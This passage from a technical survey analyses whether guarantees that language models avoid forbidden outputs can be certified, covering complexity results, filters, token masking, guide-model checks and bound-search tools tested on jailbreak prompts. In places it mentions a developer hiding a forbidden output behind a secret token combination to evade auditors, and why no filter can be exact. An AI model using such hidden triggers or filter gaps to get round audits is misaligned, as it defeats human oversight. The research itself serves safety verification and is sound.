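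Other hardware clamps out-of-range numbers to the nearest limit instead of wrapping them around. If the limits are −127 and 127, subtracting 127 and then adding it back turns −5 into 0 but leaves 5 unchanged, just as ReLU does. A layer whose formula is linear can therefore be non-linear when it runs, and a checker that relies on linear algebra could wrongly approve it.

A proof about a model's weights in exact arithmetic may not hold for the program people use. An auditor also needs to know the number format, the rounding and overflow rules, and the order of operations. These results concern what a model can do with suitable weights. They don't show whether training would find such weights.

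### How hard the bounded questions are

Computer scientists classify decidable problems by the time or memory they need as the input gets longer. Each of these classes contains the ones before it:

- **P**: an algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time.
- **NP**: every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.
- **PSPACE**: a polynomial amount of memory is enough, however long the computation takes.
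- **EXP**: exponential time is enough.
- **NEXPTIME**: every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time.
- **EXPSPACE**: an exponential amount of memory is enough.

A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Unlike P and NP, P and EXP are known to differ, so an EXP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm.

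The way we write a limit on length also affects whether an algorithm counts as fast, because we measure running time relative to the size of the input. In binary, the limit 1,000,000 takes only 20 digits, so an algorithm that tries a million lengths takes exponential time. In unary, the limit takes a million marks, and the same algorithm counts as fast.

| Question | Limit | Complexity | Source |
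|---|---|---|---|
| Does a consistent ReLU model give some string probability above c? | polynomial length | NP-complete | Chen and colleagues |
| Do a ReLU model and an automaton agree on all strings up to a given length? | length in binary | EXP-hard | Marzouk and de la Higuera |
| Do a consistent network and a consistent automaton differ by more than c on some string? | given length, even with 2-bit numbers | NP-hard | Marzouk and de la Higuera |
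| Does a state space model accept some input? | length in unary | NP-complete | Alsmann and Lange |
| The same, for diagonal models | length in binary | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME | Alsmann and Lange |
| The same, for diagonal models | constant bit width of at least 6 | PSPACE-complete | Alsmann and Lange |
| The same, for diagonal models | bit width in binary | PSPACE-hard, in EXPSPACE | Alsmann and Lange |
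| Does a transformer accept some input? | fixed precision | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |

### The best string of limited length

Without a limit on length, the most probable string of a consistent model can be longer than any computable function of the model's size. Chen and colleagues prove that finding the most probable string among those of polynomial length is still difficult. Their proof starts from 0-1 integer programming, the problem of deciding whether n variables, each either 0 or 1, can satisfy k linear inequalities with whole-number coefficients.

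Their network treats the string as a list of values for the variables. While it reads them, it gives 0 and 1 a probability of almost ½ each and the end marker a tiny probability. It then counts how many inequalities hold. For each one, it subtracts the right side from the left to get a whole number v, and computes

ReLU(1 − v) − ReLU(−v),

which is 1 if v is at most 0 and 0 otherwise. If d inequalities hold, the end marker gets probability (d + 1)/(k + 2). If the string continues, the end marker's probability goes back to its tiny value and stays there, so the model is consistent.

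A string that satisfies d inequalities therefore has a probability of about 2^-n · (d + 1)/(k + 2). For example, take the two inequalities x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. The strings 01 and 10 satisfy both and have probability 3/16, while 00 and 11 satisfy only one and have probability 1/8. In general, some string has a probability above 2^-n · k/(k + 2) exactly when the inequalities have a solution. (The exact threshold is very slightly lower because the end marker takes a little of the probability at each step.)

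The proof needs two small qualifications, neither of which affects the hardness result. The scores that give exactly these probabilities involve logarithms and are irrational, but close rational approximations work just as well. Membership in NP also requires comparing a string's probability with c in polynomial time. Chen and colleagues assume this can be done, but the probabilities involve powers of e, so it isn't obvious how many digits the comparison needs.

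The preprint's abstract also states that the problem is APX-hard, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the highest probability unless P = NP. Chen and colleagues left this out of the abstract in the conference proceedings, but the argument in the preprint's appendix supports it. A string's probability is proportional to d + 1, so a string with nearly the highest probability satisfies nearly as many inequalities as possible. Inequalities can express logical clauses with three variables each, and getting arbitrarily close to the maximum number of satisfied clauses is NP-hard.

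Each string has only one path through a recurrent network, whereas it can have several through a probabilistic automaton that generates strings. The difficulty for recurrent networks comes from the number of states, which can be exponential in the size of the network.

The threshold in this proof halves with every additional variable. If the threshold is fixed instead, the prefix search up to a polynomial length needs only polynomially many model evaluations.

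### Comparing a network with an automaton

Marzouk and de la Higuera limit the length of the strings on which a network and an automaton must agree. They use the one-letter network whose probabilities first differ from those of a one-state automaton when a simulated Turing machine halts. The two agree on all strings of up to m letters exactly when the machine doesn't halt within m steps. If m is written in binary, deciding whether a machine halts within m steps is EXP-complete, so the comparison is EXP-hard.

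There is only one string of each length, so we could check them all, but a length limit written in 60 binary digits already allows about 10^18 strings. This result means that every method must sometimes do an exponential amount of work. The network still needs numbers of unlimited precision to simulate the machine.

Their result about differences larger than c needs almost no precision. One of the two models is a network with no working memory, which at every step writes 0 or 1 with probability 0.4 each and stops with probability 0.2. The other is an automaton that picks one of k logical clauses at random. It writes bits with the same probabilities, except that after n bits it stops with probability 0.8 if they satisfy the clause it picked. On a string of n bits that satisfies N of the clauses, the two probabilities differ by

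0.6 · 0.4^n · N/k.

On all other strings, the difference is smaller than the largest of these. The difference therefore exceeds 0.6 · 0.4^n · (k − 1)/k on some string exactly when some choice of values satisfies all the clauses, so deciding whether it ever does is NP-hard.

The difficulty in this example comes entirely from the automaton. The result shows that giving a network fewer bits doesn't make such comparisons easy, but it shows little about recurrence. Because this network is equivalent to a one-state automaton, linear algebra can decide in polynomial time whether the two models are exactly equal, while deciding whether they differ by more than c is harder. This reverses the earlier pattern, in which allowing a tolerance made an undecidable comparison decidable.

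### Inputs to state space models

Alsmann and Lange show that deciding whether a state space model accepts some short input is NP-complete. To see why this is hard, suppose the tokens 1, 2 and 3 add 3, 5 and 8 to a running total, and the model accepts if the total is 11 and no token appears twice. It accepts the input "1 3", because 3 + 8 = 11. With a hundred tokens and large numbers, there are 2^100 combinations, and deciding whether one of them gives the right total is NP-hard. Alsmann and Lange's proof uses several totals at once. The problem is also in NP, because we can quickly check that the model accepts a short input by running the model on it.

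Fixed precision limits the length of the shortest accepted input. A model with L layers, each with d numbers of b bits, has L·d·b bits of hidden state. If an accepted input is long enough, the model must be in the same state at two positions, and we can delete the tokens between them without changing what happens afterwards. Repeating this gives an accepted input of at most 2^(2Ldb) tokens, according to Alsmann and Lange. The same argument gives a smaller bound of 2^(Ldb) if we always keep the last token. The smaller bound is 4,096 tokens for one layer with two 6-bit numbers, and about 3 · 10^4816 tokens for one layer with 1,000 16-bit numbers.

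A search up to this limit needs little memory because it can guess the input one token at a time and keep only the current state and a step counter. These take a few kilobytes in the larger example. A real computer can't rely on guessing correctly, but Walter Savitch proved in 1970 that replacing the guesses with a systematic search at most squares the memory needed. The problem is therefore in PSPACE, although the search can take exponential time.

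For diagonal models, the problem is also PSPACE-hard. Alsmann and Lange translate formulas of temporal logic into models. Such formulas describe sequences of events, for example "the alarm stays on until someone answers", and deciding whether any finite sequence satisfies a given formula is PSPACE-complete. The model has one or two layers for each part of the formula, and each layer computes whether its part is true at the current position. It reads the sequence backwards, because it can remember earlier tokens but can't look ahead. For "φ until ψ", where φ and ψ are 1 when true and 0 when false, a layer can compute

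hₜ = φₜ · (1 − ψₜ) · hₜ₋₁ + ψₜ.

The published construction leaves out the factor (1 − ψₜ), so h keeps growing while both parts are true. With six-bit integers that wrap around, h would eventually return to 0 and give a wrong answer. Including the factor keeps h at 0 or 1.

This step multiplies the hidden state by a number that depends on the input. Time-invariant models can't do that, and the exact complexity of the problem for them is still open. It is NP-hard if the bit width is part of the input, but nobody has shown that it is PSPACE-hard.

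### Transformers and feedforward networks

Attention layers make the problem harder. Bergsträßer and colleagues study transformers in which each attention head reads a single earlier or later position. They prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input, or whether two of them accept the same inputs, is EXPSPACE-complete. A small transformer of this kind can check a counter that runs through a doubly exponential number of values, about 2^(2^N), so its shortest accepted input can be that long. For a recurrent model with fixed precision, that length is at most singly exponential. Current recurrent language models keep some attention layers, so the smaller bound doesn't automatically apply to them.

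If we fix the length of the input, a recurrent network becomes a feedforward network with one copy of the update for each token. For feedforward networks with real-number arithmetic, it is NP-complete to decide whether some input within given linear limits leads to an output within given linear limits. Once we know which ReLU neurons are active, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and these are easy to solve. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that rounding to a fixed number of bits does not make the decision problem easier. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that the problem is PSPACE-hard if the requirement can be an arbitrary formula about individual bits.

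### Hard cases and trained models

All these proofs use networks designed to encode a puzzle. They show that no algorithm can be fast on every network, though most of the results assume that the relevant complexity classes differ. A network trained on ordinary text may still be easy to check. Software often solves integer programs with thousands of variables, although the general problem is NP-complete, and exact search turned out to be feasible for trained translation models.

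Hardness results also describe how the work grows as models get larger, so we can't use them to predict how long it would take to check one particular model. Even if checks on many trained models have been fast, the next one may be slow. A tool that never gives a wrong answer will sometimes have to run for a very long time or answer "don't know".

An auditor who doesn't trust a model's developer has more reason to worry about the worst case. The adding model above needs only one simple layer, and a developer could use the same design to make a forbidden output depend on a secret combination of tokens. NP-hardness alone doesn't guarantee that the combination is hard to find, because many instances of an NP-hard problem are easy. To hide it reliably, the developer would need a problem that is hard in almost every instance, like those used in cryptography.

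## Which guarantees about forbidden outputs can be certified in principle?

A guarantee that a model won't produce forbidden output can take several forms, and the form determines whether an algorithm can check it. Let c be a threshold chosen by the auditor, and suppose again that the model computes with exact numbers. Four guarantees need separate treatment:

- **Named string:** one particular string has probability at most c.
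- **Per-string limit:** every string in a forbidden set has probability at most c.
- **Total limit:** all the strings in the forbidden set together have probability at most c.
- **All prompts:** one of these guarantees holds after every prompt that anyone could send.

An auditor can often describe the forbidden set with a finite automaton, which makes it a regular set. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) points out that an automaton can check a text for banned phrases in one step per symbol. It can also take some context into account, for example by banning a word unless a particular word comes directly after it.

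### One named string

The named-string guarantee is decidable for every recurrent language model, consistent or not. The auditor runs the model once on the string, multiplies the next-token probabilities, and compares the product with c using exact arithmetic.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, use the same calculation to measure how readily transformers reproduce their training data. They give a model the beginning of a passage and compute the probability that it continues with the original text. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, LLaMA 1 13B does so with probability 0.1431, or about once in seven attempts.

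That number applies to top-k sampling with k = 40, which discards all but the 40 most probable tokens at each step and rescales the rest to sum to one. If those 40 tokens have 95% of the probability at every step, a 50-token string made only of kept tokens becomes (1/0.95)^50, or about 13, times as probable as under the model's own distribution. A string containing any discarded token gets probability zero. A guarantee therefore has to specify the decoding method as well as the model.

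### Every string in a forbidden set

If the forbidden set is finite, the auditor can check its strings one by one. For infinite regular sets, the per-string limit is undecidable by the corollary of Marzouk and de la Higuera. They state it in terms of a model's threshold language, the set of strings with probability at least c, and ask whether a given automaton accepts any string in it. Their proof uses an automaton that accepts every string. (Their statement of the problem has a union sign where it needs an intersection. The best-string theorem on which they rely also concerns probabilities above c, not equal to it, but this makes no difference because the two cases in its network are far apart.)

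The same network shows that the question is undecidable even if only strings of even length are forbidden, rather than all strings. If the simulated machine halts after T steps, the string a^(3T+5) has a probability above 0.25. The string with one more letter is 0.731 times as probable, which is still above 0.18. One of these two strings has even length. If the machine never halts, no string has a probability above 0.12. An algorithm that could decide whether any even-length string has a probability above 0.12 would therefore solve the halting problem.

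Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether we can decide if a network's threshold language, the set of strings with probability at least c, is regular. It always is, because at most 1/c strings can be that probable and every finite set is regular. They also leave open whether we can decide if a given automaton accepts exactly the threshold language. We can't for ReLU networks, because if the automaton accepts nothing, we would have to decide whether any string reaches the threshold, which is undecidable.

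For a consistent model, the prefix search produces the complete list of strings with probability above c, and the auditor can check whether any of them is forbidden, so the per-string limit is decidable. The search can also drop a prefix as soon as no continuation of it could be forbidden, which sometimes lets it finish on inconsistent models too. For example, if all forbidden outputs begin with b and the only endless output with substantial probability is aaa…, the search drops that output at its first letter and can then finish.

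### A billion harmless-looking paraphrases

A limit on the probability of each string doesn't rule out a dangerous answer that can be worded in many ways. If the answer has a billion paraphrases, each with probability 5 · 10^-10, every paraphrase is under a limit of 10^-9, but together they make up half of the model's outputs.

In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) define a "domain certificate" using a per-string limit: after every prompt, each forbidden response must have a probability of at most ε. Their example is a company that can tolerate one forbidden response per year from a system that answers ten requests per second. The system answers about 315 million requests in a year, and they recommend an ε of about 10^-9. This is strict enough if the company is worried about one particular response. With the billion paraphrases above, a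 system that met the limit could still give about five forbidden responses per second.

Emde and colleagues note that adding up the probability limits for all forbidden strings would bound their total probability. They consider this intractable because the number of forbidden strings grows exponentially with length and the set is hard to describe precisely. In practice, they evaluate their certificates on a finite collection of sample responses, which is feasible but leaves out every paraphrase outside the collection.

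In real models, the total probability of a set of near-identical strings can be much higher than the probability of any one of them. For the *Gatsby* passage, Cooper and colleagues list three continuations that match the original exactly or almost exactly, with probabilities of 0.1477, 0.1431 and 0.0671. Each would pass a limit of 0.15, but their total is 0.3579. For some other passages, the exact text has probability 0 under top-k sampling, while its near-copies have a total probability above 0.85. When Cooper and colleagues also counted near-copies, the share of Wikipedia passages that the model OLMo 2 32B reproduced with a probability of at least 0.001 rose from 1.42% to 2.57%.

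Checking every near-copy separately isn't feasible. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than 10^12 variants that differ from it in at most two tokens.

### The total probability of a forbidden set

For recurrent models in general, no algorithm can decide whether a forbidden set's total probability is at most c, or even estimate the total. If the set contains all finite strings, its total is the sum that determines whether the model is consistent, which no algorithm can estimate even to within 0.4.

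For consistent models, the enumeration algorithm also computes the total probability of forbidden strings to within any tolerance ε > 0. It stops when the strings it has examined have a combined probability above 1 − ε. The forbidden strings it has found then have a combined probability at most ε below the true total.

Comparing the total with c exactly is still undecidable. We adapt the following example from the network that Chen and colleagues use to prove that equivalence is undecidable. The network has one letter, a, and simulates a Turing machine M. If M halts at step T, the network stops with probability 0.731 after exactly T letters. At every other step, it stops with probability 1/2. We can make T odd by having M track whether it has taken an even or odd number of steps and, if necessary, take an idle step before halting. Let the forbidden set be all strings of odd length.

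Suppose M never halts, and let x be the probability that the output has odd length. The model stops immediately with probability 1/2, which gives a string of length 0. Otherwise it writes an a, and the output has odd length if the rest has even length, which has probability 1 − x. So

x = ½(1 − x),

which gives x = 1/3.

Now suppose M halts after T steps. The model reaches a^T with probability 2^-T, and its probability of stopping there is 0.231 higher than before. If it stops there, the length is odd. If it writes another a, the number of letters so far is even, so the output will have odd length only with probability 1/3. Each bit of probability that moves from continuing to stopping therefore adds two thirds of itself to the total, which becomes

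1/3 + ⅔ · 0.231 · 2^-T ≈ 1/3 + 0.154 · 2^-T.

The total is about 0.41 for T = 1, and it exceeds 1/3 by about 0.00008 for T = 11 and 6 · 10^-32 for T = 101. It is at most 1/3 exactly when M never halts, so no algorithm can decide whether the limit on the total holds, even though every model in this family is consistent.

The total is still easy to estimate. If M doesn't halt in the first nine steps, the ten shortest strings have all but 2^-10 of the probability. The probabilities of the odd-length strings among them add up to 0.3330, so the total lies between 0.3330 and 0.3340. An auditor can therefore certify an upper limit of 0.334 after checking ten strings, but might search forever without certifying an upper limit of exactly 1/3. Safety thresholds are rarely precise enough for this to matter.

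The amount of computation is a more serious problem. If a model spreads its probability over 2^100 wordings, the algorithm has to examine a large share of them before it can give a useful upper limit. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives a simple example of a probability that is hard to compute, the probability that an output of a given length ends in the word "love". The obvious method adds up the probabilities of all strings of that length with that ending, and the number of such strings grows exponentially with the length.

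The total probability of a forbidden set can be hard to compute even when the model is trivial. *On the Complexity of Language Membership for Probabilistic Words* (Amarilli, Monet and colleagues, 2025) studies random texts of fixed length whose letters are independent. If a deterministic automaton describes the set, the total is easy to compute, because we can track the probability of each automaton state letter by letter. But if the set contains every text with a match for a given pattern with wildcards, computing the total is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Tracking states may not be efficient in this case, because a deterministic automaton for such a pattern can be exponentially large.

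For generative automata, even the exact comparison is decidable if the forbidden set is regular. We pair every model state with every state of the automaton that describes the set, write each pair an equation like the one for x, and solve the equations together. A recurrent model with exact numbers can have infinitely many hidden states, so this method would need infinitely many equations.

### Violations are easier to confirm than safety

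If a forbidden string's probability exceeds the per-string limit, a search through the forbidden strings will eventually find it. If the set's total probability exceeds the limit c, the running sum of its strings' probabilities will eventually pass c. Either result proves a violation, even if the search is unfinished.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) prove lower bounds on the probability that a language model gives a harmful response to a particular prompt by exploring only part of the tree of possible outputs. Any rule of thumb can guide the choice of branches, because a poor choice weakens the bound without making it false. They also assume that every continuation of a harmful prefix is harmful, so the prefix adds its whole probability to the bound and the search can skip its continuations.

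To confirm that a model has no violations, an algorithm has to rule them out for every string it hasn't examined. The halting networks show that no algorithm can do this for every safe model.

In a consistent model, the unexamined probability shrinks to zero, so a search can also confirm that the total is strictly below c whenever this is true. The search fails only if the total is exactly c. This agrees with a remark in *Analyzing Expected Outcomes and Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Programs is Hard* (2014) that if searches could confirm both upper and lower bounds on a program's expected outcome, that outcome would be computable.

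For models that may be inconsistent, it matters whether the guarantee is "at most c" or "strictly below c". Consider a program that samples an output and returns 1 if it is forbidden and 0 otherwise. Its expected outcome is the total probability of the forbidden set. Kaminski and Katoen prove that lower bounds on the expected outcome of a probabilistic program are semi-decidable, while strict upper bounds are Σ⁰₂-complete. So no search can confirm every strict upper bound that holds or refute every one that fails.

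Recurrent language models have the same problem, because calling a model inconsistent means putting a strict upper bound on the total probability of all finite strings, which must be below 1. The weaker guarantee, "at most c", is easier because a search can at least refute it whenever it is false.

### Every possible prompt

The all-prompts guarantee is undecidable even for consistent models, by the reduction from probabilistic automata. In the large-gap version of that reduction, the forbidden output is one named string, a single token followed by the end marker. The named-string guarantee is therefore undecidable when it has to hold for all prompts, although checking it for any particular prompt takes one pass of the model. Emde and colleagues call this guarantee an "atomic certificate".

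Because of the gap, estimation doesn't help here the way it does with the total limit. A search can still confirm violations by trying more and more prompts, and more and more outputs for each prompt. If prompts have a maximum length, each guarantee is as decidable as it is for a single prompt.

### When no algorithm can tell which outputs are forbidden

The discussion so far has assumed that a computer can always tell whether a given string is forbidden. This may be impossible for the many safety requirements that concern an output's meaning or effects. Amer and colleagues study filters that see a prompt and the model's finished output and either block the output or let it through. A filter is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They prove that if a model can produce every finite string, an exact filter exists if and only if membership in the forbidden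 set is decidable. Recurrent language models can produce every finite string because softmax gives each one a positive probability.

An algorithm that decides membership in the set of forbidden strings can serve as an exact filter. Conversely, an exact filter lets us decide whether any string w is forbidden. We try all prompts and all sequences of random choices until the model produces w, then check whether the filter blocks it. This search always ends because the model can produce every string. If membership is undecidable, every filter must make infinitely many mistakes, because a table of corrections could fix any finite number. In particular, a filter that blocks every forbidden output also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

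Suppose a coding assistant must not write any program that performs a certain harmful action. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary program does this, for the same reason that none can tell whether a program ever prints "boom". We can still confirm that a program is harmful by running it until it performs the action. False statements of arithmetic are even harder to recognise, because Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no search can confirm that every false statement is false, or that every true one is true.

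An undecidable forbidden set also makes the per-string and total limits undecidable for consistent models. For any string w, we can build a consistent network that writes w with probability above 0.99, using the same kind of counter as the network that writes a hundred a's. The total probability of the forbidden set is then above 0.99 if w is forbidden and below 0.01 if it isn't. An algorithm that could check either limit for c = ½, or estimate the total to within 0.4, could therefore decide whether w is forbidden.

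Amer and colleagues note that their theorem concerns the number of mistakes and puts no lower bound on the average error. For any probability distribution over outputs, some finite set of strings has more than 99.9% of the probability. A filter could contain a table of the permitted strings in that set and block everything else. It would never pass a forbidden output, and it would block a permitted one with a probability below 0.1%. Such a table always exists, but no algorithm can produce it in every case.

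A low average error may not be enough against an attacker. If one request in a thousand comes from an attacker who gets a forbidden output past the filter half the time, the expected loss per request is at least 1/2,000 of the smallest loss such an output causes, however well the filter works for ordinary users.

An exact filter also exists whenever outputs have a maximum length, because the forbidden set is then finite. But if membership in the forbidden set is undecidable without that limit, no algorithm can construct the right filter for every maximum length. If a program is certain to stop within a number of steps that we can compute from its text, a filter can run it and check what it does.

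Another option is to control what a program does while it runs. A monitor that observes every action and can stop it before it happens can block exactly the harmful actions, even though no filter can always recognise harmful programs from their text. This doesn't work if the harm comes from showing a text to a reader, because the monitor would then have to judge the text, as a filter does.

Auditors usually avoid undecidable membership by using a classifier, a program that labels any text as harmful or harmless. Nazeri and colleagues, for example, need only a way to query such a program or a human moderator. With a classifier, the forbidden set is the set of texts it labels harmful, so membership is decidable. But any certificate then applies to that set, which may differ from the set of texts people consider harmful.

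The table assumes a regular forbidden set, except in the last row.

| Guarantee | Any recurrent language model | Consistent models |
|---|---|---|
| Named string has probability at most c | Decidable | Decidable |
| Each forbidden string has probability at most c | Undecidable, but a search confirms violations | Decidable |
| Forbidden set has total probability at most c | Undecidable, even to estimate, but a search confirms violations | Undecidable, but an algorithm can estimate the total to any accuracy |
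| Any of these guarantees after every prompt | Undecidable, but a search confirms violations | Undecidable, even to estimate, but a search confirms violations |
| Per-string or total limit when membership in the forbidden set is undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable, even to estimate the total |

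## What do existing methods certify or estimate instead?

No algorithm can decide, for every recurrent language model, whether some prompt makes a forbidden output likely. Developers must still decide whether to release a particular model, and each method they use involves a compromise. Some methods change the system so that a limit on forbidden outputs holds whatever the model does. Others leave the model unchanged but cover one prompt at a time, produce an estimate instead of a proof, or sometimes fail to reach an answer. Most of these methods need only next-token probabilities, so they apply to both recurrent models and transformers, although researchers have mostly tested them on transformers.

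### Masking tokens with a finite automaton

The most direct way to prevent a forbidden output is to give it zero probability. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) does this with a finite automaton that tracks the text as the model generates it. Before each token, the program looks up which tokens the automaton's current state allows, sets the probabilities of all others to zero, and rescales the allowed tokens' probabilities to sum to one. An index computed in advance lists the allowed tokens for each state, so the lookup adds little time.

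Suppose a model gives a, b and EOS a probability of 1/3 each at every step, and the forbidden pattern is ab. The automaton only has to track whether the last letter was an a. If it was, the program removes b and raises a and EOS to 1/2 each. Strings containing ab have a total probability of 1/4 under the original model and 0 under the masked one.

When the forbidden set is regular, masking makes its total probability zero after every prompt, which is the strongest guarantee an auditor could ask for. This holds even for the networks in the undecidability proofs. The auditor doesn't need to determine whether a harmful prompt exists, because the masking program would remove the forbidden output.

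Patterns consist of characters, but a model writes tokens, and *SGLang* (2023) points out that the two don't correspond one to one. Banning the token "ab" doesn't stop the model from writing "a" and then "b", so the automaton has to process the characters of every token. The program must also avoid prefixes that have no permitted ending. And masking can make a consistent model inconsistent. If the program forbids ending the text before it contains a b, and the probability of b falls fast enough as the text grows, the text may never end.

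Like top-k sampling, masking can make the remaining strings more probable, so an upper limit on each string's probability that was proved for the original model may not hold for the masked one. In the example, the probability of aaaa rises from 0.004 to 0.021.

The bigger weakness is that an automaton checks patterns rather than meaning, so a ban on the name of a chemical doesn't cover its formula, a misspelling or a translation. Strict constraints can also make answers worse on some tasks, as *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) notes.

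### Comparing answers with a small guide model

A list of banned patterns can't keep a chatbot on its subject. For that purpose, Emde and colleagues train a second, much smaller language model, the guide, only on texts about the permitted subject. Their method, VALID, has four steps:

1. The main model L reads the prompt x and writes a complete answer y of N tokens.
2. The program computes L(y|x), the probability of this answer given the prompt, and G(y), the probability that the guide gives the same answer without seeing the prompt.
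3. If L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y), the program releases the answer. The number k controls how far the two models may differ per token.
4. Otherwise, the program discards the answer and tries again. After T failed attempts, it declines to answer.

Let M(y|x) be the probability that the user receives y. If y fails the test in step 3, M(y|x) is 0. If y passes, then L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y), so each attempt produces y with at most this probability. There are at most T attempts, so in both cases

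M(y|x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side. If an attacker finds a prompt that makes L(y|x) very large, y fails the test.

In an example from the paper, the main model gives each token of an answer probability 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 if the answer is relevant and 0.01 if it isn't. If we set k = 2, an answer passes when the main model's probability is at most four times the guide's per token. The relevant answer passes because its ratio is 2, and the irrelevant one fails because its ratio is 10. With T = 1, the probability of producing a particular irrelevant answer of ten tokens is at most 4^10 · 0.01^10, or about 10^-14, after any prompt.

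This is the named-string guarantee for all prompts, which is undecidable for models in general. VALID avoids the theorem because it needs no information about L, the main model. L could be the network that answers F after some prompt if and only if a Turing machine halts. If the guide gives F a probability of 10^-12, the user will almost never receive it, whether or not the machine halts.

Adding up the limits for individual answers gives a limit on the total probability of the forbidden set that holds for every prompt. For forbidden answers of at most N tokens, this limit is T · 2^(kN) times the guide's total probability for the set. An auditor would then have to examine only the guide's distribution instead of a separate one for each prompt. But with the settings that Emde and colleagues use, the limit would be of little use. The value of k that best separated medical answers from others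 was 5.35, so for 20 tokens the factor 2^(kN) is about 10^32. To get a limit of 10^-9, the guide's total would have to be below 10^-41. A factor that didn't grow with length would give a tighter limit, but the program would then reject many long, relevant answers, because the ratio between the two models' probabilities also grows with length.

The medical tests used Llama-3-8B as the main model and a guide with 184 million parameters. Emde and colleagues also ran tests on Shakespeare and computer science news. When they set k so that the program rejected 10% of relevant answers, 95% of the irrelevant sample answers had limits below 10^-10 for all three subjects.

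VALID lowers the score on PubMedQA, a benchmark of questions about medical research. Emde and colleagues counted a question as correct only if the model chose the right option and VALID accepted the corresponding written answer. The score was 73.4% without VALID, 66.7% with a limit of 10^-5 and 47.7% with a limit of 10^-10. A company that needs a limit of about 10^-9, as in their example of one tolerated response per year, would get a score close to the lowest of these. The score might fall less with a better guide.

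The guide doesn't take the prompt as input, so it can't detect whether an answer fits the question. Emde and colleagues imagine a tax chatbot that replies "Once a year" to someone who asks how often to shower. The guide may also fail to distinguish a sentence from its opposite, so dangerous medical advice can pass as medical text.

### Upper and lower limits for one prompt

Masking and VALID protect users only while someone runs the extra program. *BEAVER* points out that anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can leave that program out. Developers of open models therefore also need to know how the model behaves without it.

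*BEAVER* computes lower and upper bounds on the total probability of forbidden responses to one prompt. It builds a tree of prefixes and always processes the most probable remaining prefix or complete response next. For an unfinished prefix, it runs the model once to get the probability of each possible next token. For a complete response, it uses a checking program to label the response permitted or forbidden. The lower bound is the total probability of the forbidden responses found so far, and the upper bound is that total plus all the unresolved probability.

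In the paper's toy example, a user asks for a command that lists files. The forbidden set contains every response with certain strings, among them "rm", the command that deletes files. The limits change as follows:

| Response checked | Probability | Label | Limits on the forbidden total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | | 0 to 1 |
| ls -la | 0.30 | permitted | 0 to 0.70 |
| ls | 0.18 | permitted | 0 to 0.52 |
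| echo ~ | 0.10 | permitted | 0 to 0.42 |
| rm -rf /home | 0.09 | forbidden | 0.09 to 0.42 |

The search stops after eight runs of the model because no unresolved item has a probability above the chosen tolerance of 0.08. But these items have a total probability of 0.33, so a small tolerance doesn't guarantee a narrow range. If the checker can label a prefix forbidden as soon as a banned command appears, the lower limit rises to 0.17 after only five runs.

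Any method that explores the tree one prefix at a time must expand every prefix whose probability is above the tolerance. *BEAVER* expands only those prefixes, so no such method can reach the tolerance with fewer runs. The proofs assume that generation ends with probability one, which a maximum length ensures. For an inconsistent model, the limits would still be correct, as with the prefix search, but the gap between them might never close.

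The experiments covered five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and 300 prompts for each of three tasks. Each prompt combined a request with instructions designed to break the model's safety training, and responses were limited to 16 or 32 tokens. *BEAVER* classifies a prompt as risky if it proves that forbidden responses have a total probability above 10%, and as safe if it proves that the total is at most 10%. In the test for toxic text, it classified 279 prompts as risky for Llama-3.3-70B and one as safe, with 20 unresolved. For Qwen3-4B, it classified 54 as risky and 142 as safe. A simpler verifier, which samples responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones, proved only 34 prompts risky for the Llama model within the same budget. In the test for insecure code, *BEAVER* left between 120 and 161 of the 300 prompts unresolved, depending on the model.

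This certifies the total limit, and it took about two minutes per prompt. But 10% is a very high threshold for a serious harm, and a much lower one would be hard to certify because all unexplored probability counts towards the upper limit. In these experiments, *BEAVER* kept only enough of the most probable tokens at each step to cover 99% of the probability, so the first step alone could leave up to 1% unresolved.

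Long outputs are another obstacle, so for reasoning models *BEAVER* samples a chain of reasoning and bounds only the answer that follows it. Of 164 chains in which Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking had drafted code that passed the security check, 80 led to answers that *BEAVER* proved risky. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft had stopped just before the insecure line.

Certificates for single prompts also support statistical claims about collections of prompts. Using 300 randomly drawn prompts, *BEAVER* shows with 95% confidence that each of the five models is risky on at least 42% of the prompts in a collection designed to extract email addresses. A claim about the share of risky prompts in a collection can't rule out a harmful prompt elsewhere.

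A tree search may be able to prove that forbidden outputs are possible even when they are very rare. Nazeri and colleagues steer their search towards prefixes whose hidden activations resemble those of harmful responses. In one test, they asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and counted any response that named one of three chemicals as harmful. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful response. The tree search proved that harmful responses had a total probability of at least 4 · 10^-7 under top-10 sampling at temperature 1.

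Their upper limit of 0.052 for the same case came from a standard statistical formula. If n samples contain no forbidden output, then with 95% confidence the true probability is at most 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which is roughly 3.7/n. To certify a limit of 10^-9 this way, an auditor would need about 3.7 billion clean samples for a single prompt. Published ranges for the probability of a safe response are often wide too. In *Lumos* (2025), the median lower and upper limits for Qwen3-4B were 0.77 and 1 across ten requests with sampled jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safety training.

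### Estimating rare outputs

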